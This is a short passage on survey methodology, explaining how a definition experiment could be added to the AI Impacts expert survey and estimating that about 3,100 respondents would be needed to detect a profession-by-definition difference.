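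A large survey could include the experiment with little extra effort. AI Impacts already asks random subsets of its respondents different questions, and it makes most of these assignments independently, so one experiment doesn't distort another.

Testing whether a definition affects two professions differently takes many more respondents. Suppose the definition raises agreement by 10 percentage points more among security researchers than among linguists. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need about 770 people in each of four groups: each profession with the definition and each without it. That is roughly 3,100 experts, more than the 2,778 who took part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.
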